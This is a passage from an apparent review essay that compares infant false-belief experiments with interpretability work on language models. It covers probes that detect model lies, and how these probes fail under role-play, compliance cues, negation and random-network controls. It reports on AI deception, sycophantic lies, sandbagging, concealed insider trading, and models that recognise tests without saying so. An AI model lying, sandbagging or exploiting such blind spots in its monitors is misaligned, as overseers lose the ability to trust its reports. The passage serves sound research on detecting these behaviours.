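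The researchers traced this crossover to an attention check. To make sure people were watching, Kovács and colleagues had asked them to press another key when the character left. The character had to leave at different moments to end up with different beliefs, so the time of this keypress varied with the belief. The keypress came latest in the two conditions with the slowest reactions. People often react more slowly when they have just made another response.

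The next experiments separated the timing from the belief. The researchers summarised the crossover as a single number, which is zero if the character's belief has the same effect regardless of what the participants themselves believe.

| Films | Character's belief varies | Timing of the check varies with the condition | Crossover (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, three replications | Yes | Yes | 175, 121 and 66 |
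| A wall blocks the character's view | No | Yes | 109 |
| No character; people respond to a lightbulb | No | Yes | 86 |
| People respond when the character returns, always at 19.2 seconds | Yes | No | 12 |
| Character present; lightbulb at times unrelated to belief | Yes | No | 5 and −33 |

The crossover appeared whenever the timing differed between conditions, even with no character in the film, and nearly disappeared when the timing was the same. In the last pair of experiments, each extra second of delay in the check slowed the response to the ball by about 10 to 12 milliseconds. The lightbulb film is an inanimate control of the kind Heyes had proposed for infants.

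Phillips and colleagues also asked people to press the key when the ball was absent. This should have reversed the pattern of reaction times, because a character who expects no ball should now speed people up, but the pattern stayed the same.

El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues, in *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*, dispute the timing explanation because the slowing after a keypress usually lasts a few hundred milliseconds, and the two responses in the original task were at least three seconds apart. They also argue that moving the check to the character's return lets people stop watching when the character forms a belief.

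One study used new films in which every event happened at the same time in every condition, and kept the check at the character's departure. The effect remained among 57 adults. People who expected no ball detected it 12 milliseconds faster when the character expected it (95% confidence interval about 1 to 23 milliseconds, p = 0.028), and there was no crossover. Differences in timing therefore cannot explain this result, although the effect is small.

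Another confound remains in the new films. Whenever the character left believing the ball had gone, people had just watched it roll out of the scene. In the films where people expected no ball, they saw it leave twice if the character expected none either, but only once if the character expected it to be there. Watching the ball leave twice might make people less ready to see it. A wall that blocked the character's view of the ball would test this. If people still responded faster in the films where the ball left only once, the character's belief could not be the reason.

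The attention check can't explain the infant result, because the infants pressed no keys, and Phillips and colleagues say their experiments don't bear on it. Heyes instead proposes that the character's return distracted the infants and made them forget that the ball had left, so they themselves expected it to be there. Rothmaler (2023) reports that replications of similar effects with added control conditions have had mixed results, and that researchers still debate whether people are really attributing mental states.

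### Lie detectors and role-play

Researchers who train probes to detect lies face a similar difficulty. They need false statements from a model that can also give the true answer, and they often get them by instructing the model to lie. The instruction also changes the model's activations, just as an actor's departure changes the film an infant watches. A probe trained on such data might detect the instruction rather than the lie.

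*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on models playing characters who deny basic facts. The 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which a persona's beliefs conflict with reality, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 answers. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, for example, the assistant said it was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it.

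An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model gives as an assistant. This definition leaves open whether a role-playing model has a belief and, if so, whose it is. A test of whether a probe tracks truth only needs a model that can give the right answer but gives a wrong one in character.

On Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, most of the earlier probes at first had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and every false one an instruction to play a persona. A probe that distinguished only between these two kinds of instruction would have scored perfectly.

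The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona instruction, including the true answer that the model had given as an assistant. The instruction no longer indicated which answer was true. The score of one probe, trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Another probe reads the model's activations as it replies to the question "Did you lie?" after each answer. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually ranked the false answer above the true one.

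The true answers were now out of character, so the probes might have been reacting to text the model would not have produced. The researchers checked this by placing both answers after the assistant instruction, where the false ones were out of character. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 there, so unusual text alone does not explain the drop. It seems to matter whether the true or the false answer fits the instruction.

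### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Three smaller datasets test specific explanations. In each, the researchers paired truth with the opposite of a cue that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones. Here the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and after 16 rounds it finds the wrong answer more probable in every test pair.
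- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 is 13, and is free to agree or disagree. The false answer matches what the persona believes.
- **Compliance.** The model must give a sum in square brackets. The true answer is in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and the false answer is in the required form.

A probe should score close to 1 on all three if it tracks truth and close to 0 if it tracks the cue. The table gives the AUCs for Llama and describes each probe by its training data.

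| Training material | Each answer after its own instruction | Both after the persona instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
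| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" after each answer | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
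| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests on Llama. The compliance test was the most damaging, and all but one probe scored below 0.4 on it. The exception, trained on a single question about deception, scored 0.00 on the persona belief test, so it hardly tracks truth any better.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a simple new probe on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. They added questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, such as by saying "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They supplied both possible answers and labelled the true one as honest, although it disobeyed the instruction and was less probable. The probe therefore could not learn to track compliance or likelihood instead of truth.

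Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since the researchers chose its training data to separate truth from these cues. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. When the researchers supplemented the chat-format statements with the instructions to answer wrongly, the AUC measured with both answers after the persona instruction rose from 0.89 to 0.98. Leaving out the chemical statements made almost no difference, so the extra topic does not explain the gain.

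The new probe also worked well on two smaller models, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, where its average AUC across personas was at least 0.90. It was weaker on some fictional personas, falling to 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt scored higher on Gemma 3, 0.93 to 0.90, when both answers came after the persona instruction.

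That rival's results on Llama complicate the explanation, because it scored 0.03 on the compliance test but 0.90 on the personas. If it responded to all disobedient answers as it did to wrong brackets, it should have failed on the personas too, since a true answer there also disobeys the instruction. Breaking a formatting rule and stepping out of character may affect the activations differently, and the bracket test measures only the effect of the first.

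### Visible features of the answer

A probe can also succeed by picking up information that anyone could read in the answer. Villuri and colleagues tested this with models that wrote conclusions to logical arguments in their own words. They compared probes of the activations with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

Under keyword grading, the visible features reached an AUC of 0.87 and the probe reached 0.86. Two stronger language models then graded the answers more carefully. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features scored 0.95 under strict grading and 0.97 under lenient grading, while the probe scored 0.82 and 0.84. Combining the visible features with the probe did not improve the score. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so wrong answers were usually recognizable from their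 visible features.

Keyword marking was another source of error. The keywords in an answer depend partly on its length and form, and activations carry information about these too. A probe could therefore predict the keyword mark without tracking whether the conclusion was right. Testing the probe on new arguments would not reveal this, because the same marking rule applied to them. Under the more careful marking, the share of answers counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

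A signal could also track visible features of the question. Before the model had written anything, a classifier using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe. A probe that appears to detect a coming mistake may only be detecting that the question is hard.

Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this design cannot show that the activations contain anything more. Their yes-or-no experiment fixed the form of the answer to avoid the problem, but a probe that never saw the premises still scored 0.82, because some false conclusions are implausible on their own. They removed this cue with a maze task, in which the model reads a series of moves and judges whether a stated final position is right. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone does not reveal the answer.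 A classifier given only the position scored exactly 0.50. On paths of two or three moves, a probe of the activations scored 0.70, a smaller signal but much harder to attribute to the wording.

The same comparison would be useful for *Inside-Out*. A classifier trained only on the length and form of each name would show how much of the probe's ranking these features could explain.

### Opposing the rival explanation

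The most informative of these experiments use cases where the rival explanation predicts the opposite result. Removing a cue is less informative. If the Low and Watts effect came entirely from the actress's turn, removing the turn should bring the score to zero, but the score would also fall to zero if viewers had stopped paying attention. Reversing the turn should make the score negative, which inattention would not do.

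A simple model shows how to interpret such a test. Suppose a probe's score depends on truth (t) and on one cue (c), such as compliance. Each is +1 or −1:

score = a·t + b·c + noise

In ordinary data, truth and the cue go together, so c = t and the probe separates true answers from false ones with a strength of a + b. In reversed data, c = −t and the strength is a − b. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then a strength of g gives

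AUC = Φ(√2 · g / σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Take the invented values a = 0.5, b = 1 and σ = 2. The AUC is 0.86 in ordinary data and 0.36 in reversed data. With the cue held constant, it would be 0.64.

A score below 0.5 on a reversed test shows that the probe gives more weight to the cue than to truth, though it may still contain some information about truth. A moderately good score shows only that truth has more weight, and the probe may still use the cue. Estimating both weights requires testing true and false answers, each with and without the cue.

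Infant researchers have long used this logic to design versions of their tasks. But a toddler who sees a single test trial provides data for only one combination, so testing each new rival explanation requires another group of children. Von Klinski and colleagues could write 400 examples about brackets and run them all on the same model.

Reversed tests can rule out only the explanations that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 or higher on likelihood, persona belief and compliance. It also separated the original persona answers perfectly, but its AUC was 0.17 when both answers came after the persona instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that the probe probably tracks another cue, which they have not identified.

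## Negative controls where no belief exists

In a negative control, researchers apply a measure to a case known to lack the property being measured. A positive result there shows that the measure is faulty, even if nobody knows what caused the result. For example, if a pregnancy test turns positive when dipped in tap water, its positive results are not evidence of pregnancy.

A negative control estimates how often the signal appears when the property is absent. By Bayes' rule, a signal that is equally common with and without the property is not evidence for or against the property.

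### The toy crane

*Infants attribute false beliefs to a toy crane* (Burnside, Severdija and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) repeated Onishi and Baillargeon's false-belief looking-time experiment with a toy crane in place of the woman. Sixteen-month-olds watched the crane move several times towards a box containing an object. While the crane was away, the object changed location. The crane then came back and turned towards either the old location or the new one. The infants looked longer when it turned towards the new location, just as Onishi and Baillargeon's infants had when a woman with a false belief reached for the toy's real location.

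The crane study found a large effect (d = 0.90), meaning that the two groups' average looking times differed by 0.9 standard deviations. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) used this as their target effect size when planning a follow-up in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*. If looking times are normally distributed, an infant who saw the unexpected turn would look longer than one who saw the expected turn about 74% of the time.

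Poulin-Dubois and colleagues add that adults did not ascribe any mental states to the crane, and that Renée Baillargeon had approved the scenario. The researchers suggest that infants may be responding to something simpler than belief, both in this experiment and in the earlier ones with people, or that they may have a concept of belief and apply it far too widely.

Heyes's novelty account fits the first reading, because the crane moved in much the same sequence as the woman. Defenders of early belief understanding can reply that their theory covered all agents, meaning anything that moves by itself and pursues goals, not only people. *Where will the triangle look for it?* (Surian and Geraci, 2012) had already presented the looks of 17-month-olds as evidence that infants attribute false beliefs even to a triangle.

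The crane has no beliefs, but the experiment measures what infants expect, and infants may think it does. The crane is a negative control only if infants do not attribute beliefs to it, which the adults' answers cannot establish. Researchers could test this by having a visible machine push the crane through the same movements. If infants still looked longer at the same turn, novelty would be the better explanation. If the effect disappeared, the crane's apparent agency must have mattered.

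### A searcher who never saw the toy

The follow-up used a person who was clearly an agent but had no belief about the toy. Two women waved to the infant at the start. One then acted out the watermelon experiment with a cup as the toy. In both conditions she saw the cup move from the green box to the yellow one, and in the false-belief condition it moved back after she closed the doors. For the test, the second woman took her place and reached into one of the boxes. The second woman had not been in the scene while the cup was there, so an infant who understands that beliefs belong to particular people should have no expectation about where she will reach.

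The table gives average looking times, sorted by whether the reach fitted the first woman's belief. The last row comes from a comparison group, about two months older, who saw the same woman throughout. Its two averages are back-calculated from the published combined averages.

| Who searched | First woman's belief | Infants | Reach fitted her belief | Reach did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second woman | True | 50 | 9.0 seconds | 13.8 seconds |
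| Second woman | False | 54 | 13.0 seconds | 17.9 seconds |
| First woman | False | 48 | 6.6 seconds | 10.2 seconds |

Infants looked longer at the reach that did not fit the first woman's belief even when a second woman was reaching (p = 0.002 for true beliefs and 0.01 for false ones). Adults and four-year-olds watched a film of the false-belief version and were asked where the second woman would search. Their answers split almost evenly, 16 to 14 among the adults and 19 to 21 among the children. Burnside and colleagues acknowledge that the older viewers' looking times might have differed from their answers.

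This result is harder to reconcile with a mature understanding of belief than the crane result. Infants might have assumed that the first woman told the second where the cup was, but only one adult and none of the four-year-olds mentioned that possibility. Infants might also register that someone thinks the cup is in the yellow box without registering who thinks it. That would still be a way of tracking beliefs, but it would lead to wrong predictions whenever two people believe different things. Novelty could also explain the result, since it does not depend on who is reaching.

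Both studies reproduced the original looking pattern, which supports the first premise of the argument for hidden competence, that the signal is real. But they weaken the second premise, that the signal tracks belief.

### Replacing the scene or the system

The crane and the second woman change what the infant watches, but the infant being tested stays the same. In language model research, the usual negative control replaces the system being measured. Researchers run the same analysis on a network with random weights. This control is easier to interpret than the crane because the network has not learned anything, so nobody has to guess what it believes. Infant researchers have no equivalent, because every real infant brings some understanding to the experiment. The nearest thing would be a simulated viewer that responds only to movement and novelty.

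Researchers could also test the same model in a different setting. Anthropic's decoded descriptions, for instance, suggest that its models often recognise a test without mentioning it. A natural control would be ordinary conversations with real users, where there is no test to recognise. If the descriptions mentioned testing just as often there, the result would be as ambiguous as the crane's, because the decoding tool might be finding suspicion that does not exist, or the model might really suspect a test where there is none.

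### The dead salmon and the random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a negative control in brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the brain scan without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance.

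The researchers repeated the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on sentences not used to train it.

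According to the paper, a standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a network with random weights still preserves information about the text. It turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different lists of numbers, and a probe can learn which lists go with praise. The probe has then found information about the review, even though the network has inferred nothing from it.

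### A test against randomised networks

The paper proposes to compare a trained network with many randomised copies and not with guessing. Researchers train a probe on the real network and record its accuracy, then do the same for B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

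The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised copies each time:

- *Sentiment in film reviews.* Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None was reliably better than probes on the randomised copies, although the later layers came closer to a difference.
- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers of BERT were reliably better than the copies.
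- *Locations of places.* The probe estimated latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the copies kept the trained starting numbers for each token, and only the later processing was random. The starting numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random processing reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the random ones and were clearly ahead by the end.

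A probe that fails this test may still be reading real information, because the test measures what the model's learned computation adds. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the words and survives random processing. The choice of what to randomise also matters. If the starting numbers had been randomised too, the copies would have lost any information about geography that those numbers held from training.

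Randomised copies of Gemma would also help to test the suspicion that the form of the names may help the probe in *Inside-Out*, because such a copy contains no information about who makes the Volvo B58.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong into four kinds:

- *Estimation error.* The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for them. Reporting the best of 800 probes is an error of this kind.
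- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a straight-line pattern and the network uses a curved one.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If every true answer in the data also obeys the instructions, "the probe tracks truth" and "the probe tracks obedience" fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim.* The researchers measure one thing and report another, for example by treating the fact that a probe can read a property as evidence that the network computes it.

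The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistical care deals with the estimation error, and comparison with randomised networks exposes much of the mismatch. Neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest problem and which also affects causal explanations of networks. More of the same data does not help, because the competing explanations will fit it equally well.

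### Control tasks and selectivity

A negative control can also keep the network unchanged and replace the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether probes for grammar were reading it from a model's activations or learning the task themselves. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, using probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech.

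For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, wherever it appeared. No grammatical knowledge helps with such a task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe of ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
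|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the neural network could score almost as well by memorising arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points.

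Later researchers found weaknesses in the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so memorisation is the ideal way to solve it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Random tags do not guarantee that the activations lack the relevant information, because the activations still identify the word.

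Truth probes need a modified control. If researchers gave each statement its own random label, any probe would score 50% on new statements, and the control would be uninformative. Researchers instead have to assign the random labels to something that recurs in the test data. In a set of questions about manufacturers, for example, they could label every answer naming BMW "true" and every answer naming Volvo "false".

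A control can test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

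### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Tools that work without labels also need negative controls. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Another language model then describes each feature in words, and researchers score how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

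In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, the automatically generated descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about equally well for the trained and randomised models, especially the larger ones. The descriptions scored near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

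The descriptions of features in the random networks may have been correct, since those features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which is easy to describe accurately. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract concepts would, but the standard score did not reflect this difference.

### What passing a control leaves open

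Passing a negative control is necessary but far from sufficient, because a measure that finds a property where it is absent cannot be trusted to detect it elsewhere. A randomised network lacks factual knowledge, but it also lacks everything else that training provides, including the ability to distinguish which answers are likely and which follow instructions. A probe that tracks instruction-following could therefore score higher on the trained network than on every randomised copy and still fail von Klinski and colleagues' test with the brackets.

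Selectivity has the same limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. But a simple probe for obedience would also be highly selective, because it would have little capacity to memorise random labels.

A measure that never finds anything passes every negative control, so researchers also need a positive control, a case known to have the property. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built one by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two versions, where some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered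 43%.

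## Convergent validity and whether measures agree

If several tasks measure one ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this convergent validity, and the third premise of the argument for hidden competence depends on it.

Explicit false-belief tasks show convergent validity. Kulke points to decades of research in which quite different-looking explicit tasks correlate strongly. Age probably explains part of this correlation, since children improve on all of these tasks between three and five. Researchers have struggled to find any such agreement among implicit tasks.

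### Four gaze tasks in the same adults

The adults in Kulke's replication study took four anticipatory-looking tasks in one session, so the team could check whether the same people tended to look at the correct side in all four. The table gives the correlation (r) between each pair of tasks, with the number of people in brackets. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| | Two windows | Animated triangle | Woman who waves |
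|---|---|---|---|
| **Low and Watts** | 0.22 (51) | 0.02 (80) | 0.19 (101) |
| **Two windows** | | −0.24 (35) | −0.20 (42) |
| **Animated triangle** | | | −0.13 (65) |

None of the six correlations is reliably different from zero, and three are negative. The correlation of 0.19 between the Low and Watts task and the waving woman is the closest to significance (p = 0.054). The samples are too small to rule out a moderate correlation for every pair, but the 95% confidence intervals all exclude correlations of 0.5 or higher.

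Kulke, Reiß and colleagues made a similar comparison in *How robust are anticipatory looking measures of Theory of Mind?* They gave the two-window and triangle tasks to five-year-olds, young adults and elderly adults, and 40 participants remained in each group after exclusions. The correlations between the tasks were −0.19, 0.24 and 0.28, none of them significant. The two tasks are closely related, so they should agree if any two implicit tasks do.

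### Toddlers' looks, pupils and choices

Dörrenberg and colleagues compared four measures in two-year-olds: anticipatory looking, looking time, pupil size and an interactive task in which an adult with a true or false belief asks for the contents of a box. On the false-belief trials, looking time and pupil size correlated strongly (0.75), but the correlation was based on only ten children, who had seen the mismatched search first. This was the group in which both measures had shown an effect. Both measures also came from the same moments of the same film, and a child excited by anything on the screen will probably have wider pupils and look for longer.

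The team found no systematic agreement across tasks in measures of false-belief understanding. Pupil size correlated with success on the interactive task at 0.68 when the adult had a true belief, but at −0.04 when the adult had a false one. The analysis was exploratory and covered many combinations of scores, so an isolated high correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

According to Dörrenberg and colleagues, a longitudinal study by Thoermer and colleagues (2012) found that infants' anticipatory looking predicted their later success on explicit false-belief tasks about an object that changes place, but not on other explicit false-belief tasks. The infants may have had an early understanding of belief that was limited to such stories, or the looking test and the tasks it predicted may have shared a simpler demand, such as keeping track of a moving object.

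Kulke and Reiß's team also compared gaze with spoken answers. They showed two-window films to 460 children aged two to six, then asked where the actor would look for the ball. Children who answered correctly had looked somewhat more at the correct window, with an average difference score of 0.20 against 0.06 for the others (p = 0.03). This difference accounts for only about 1% of the variation in looking, and first looks were unrelated to the answers. The last frame was still on the screen when the children answered, so some may have pointed at the window they had just been looking at.

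### Why unreliable scores hardly correlate

Low correlations don't establish that the tasks measure different abilities, because random variation in the scores also lowers them. The standard formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of task A × reliability of task B)

where a task's reliability is the correlation it would have with an equivalent repeat of itself. Suppose two tasks measure exactly the same ability, so that the true correlation is 1, but each has a reliability of only 0.3. The observed correlation would then be 0.3. A study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and five of the six pairs in the table had fewer.

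There are signs that the scores really are this unreliable. Two of the four adult tasks had both true-belief and false-belief trials, and a viewer who follows beliefs should do well on both. The correlation between the two kinds of trial was −0.02 for the triangle and −0.14 for the waving woman. (The two kinds are not exact repeats, because a viewer who only watches the object will do well on true beliefs and badly on false ones.)

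Scores on the two-window task also varied because each person saw only one of its two films, and the films gave very different results. Kulke and Reiß's five-year-olds averaged 0.53 in False Belief 1 and −0.60 in False Belief 2. By these figures, the film a child saw accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in scores. Because the films were assigned at random, this variation weakens any correlation with another task. Correlating the scores separately for each film would remove the problem, but there were only about 20 children per film.

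Correlations among adults would also be low because nearly all of them understand false beliefs. Most of the variation in their scores must therefore come from attention, boredom or habits of looking, so even two good measures of understanding would correlate poorly. This explanation applies less to two-year-olds, whose understanding might well vary, but their scores are at least as erratic. In the new task by Dörrenberg and colleagues, toddlers who looked at the correct door first in one familiarization trial were less likely to do so in the other (r = −0.41).

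So the missing correlations are weak evidence that the tasks measure different things. They are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on premise 3, because the agreement it requires has not appeared, and researchers cannot use such erratic scores to tell which infants have the ability.

### Early probes and the word "not"

Researchers who study probes usually have only a few models but thousands of texts. Their closest equivalent to a correlation between tasks is transfer, in which they train a probe on one kind of case and test it on another. If a model has a single internal signal for truth, a probe that finds it in statements about cities should also work on statements about chemistry. Researchers can also run two probes on the same texts and check whether their scores correlate.

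Early results were encouraging. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on models' hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues (2023) did so without labels, by searching for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation receive opposite scores. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements.

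A probe could fail on negated statements if it responds to whether a city and a country belong together. It would correctly score "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Australia". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses which is true but keeps the same names, so the probe would get both wrong. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but its AUC on negated statements was close to zero between layers 4 and 10. By the middle of the model's 32 layers, it worked on both. Failures on negation may therefore depend partly on which layer the researchers chose.

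Other failures persisted in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained a signal that the first probe missed. Probes could transfer well to simpler material. One trained on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on factual statements about cities, which share hardly any wording with sums.

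Other evidence points to real transfer. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that their truth probes worked across topics and sentence structures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared these probes with classifiers that saw only the wording, and found that the probes transferred substantially better. In one comparison, both were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The wording classifier got every answer wrong, while the probe was right 7% of the time on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 55% on the 70-billion one. Both probe scores are better than the classifier's, but at 7% the probe nearly always gave the opposite of the right answer, and 55% is close to guessing.

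*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one subject (geography, science or history) separated honest answers from lies on the other two with an AUC of 1.0 in a small Qwen model. But the study used only 12 facts per subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the replies. It leaves testing on other formats to future work.

### From facts to lies

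Probes transfer less well when the cases differ in more than topic. Orgad and colleagues (2025), who included Zorik Gekhman of *Inside-Out*, found that probes often failed outside the domain they were trained on. This description of their result comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which tried to reconcile such failures with the cases where probes did transfer.

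Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. Each probe transferred well to the other four kinds, but the probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies. To produce these lies, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question with no context, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted the model's second answer as a lie if it switched to the user's answer.

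They did about as badly on a second dataset, but that result is harder to interpret. In that dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe that tracked literal truth should fail under that scoring.

Chat training may have made the 70B model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 afterwards. Both scores are too low for reliable detection.

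*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of lie detectors, with 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models in seven datasets. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report that on most of these datasets, probes trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest perform close to chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. In the hardest dataset, models say whether they know the answer to a dangerous question, and nearly all the lies are denials by a model that earlier tests had shown to know the answer. The benchmark's probe for Llama has an AUC of 0.12 on this dataset, far below chance. A probe trained the same way but read from layer 40 instead of layer 20 reaches 0.94, though it flags none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold.

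Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* whether different lies need different probes. Using Gemma 2 9B, they trained each probe on the same facts under an honest and a dishonest instruction. They left out the last few words of each fact, so the probe had to rely on the instruction's effect rather than on whether the sentence was true. Sixteen of the dishonest instructions described specific kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing or forgery. The researchers then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

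The standard instruction gave an average AUC of 0.69. The best single alternative, which the researchers chose on separate examples, reached 0.72. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but this choice used the test results, so some of the gain must be luck. To estimate how much, the researchers chose a probe on one half of each dataset and checked it on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

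Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on deceptive role-play in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on two datasets in which the model may conceal insider trading, and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The probe's AUC was 0.87 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.71 on the other and 0.61 on sandbagging.

Unreliable scores could explain much of the lack of agreement between infant tasks, but they cannot explain these gaps. The table compares probes trained on the same kind of case as the test with probes trained on something else. It also includes *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which trained probes to recognise correct answers.

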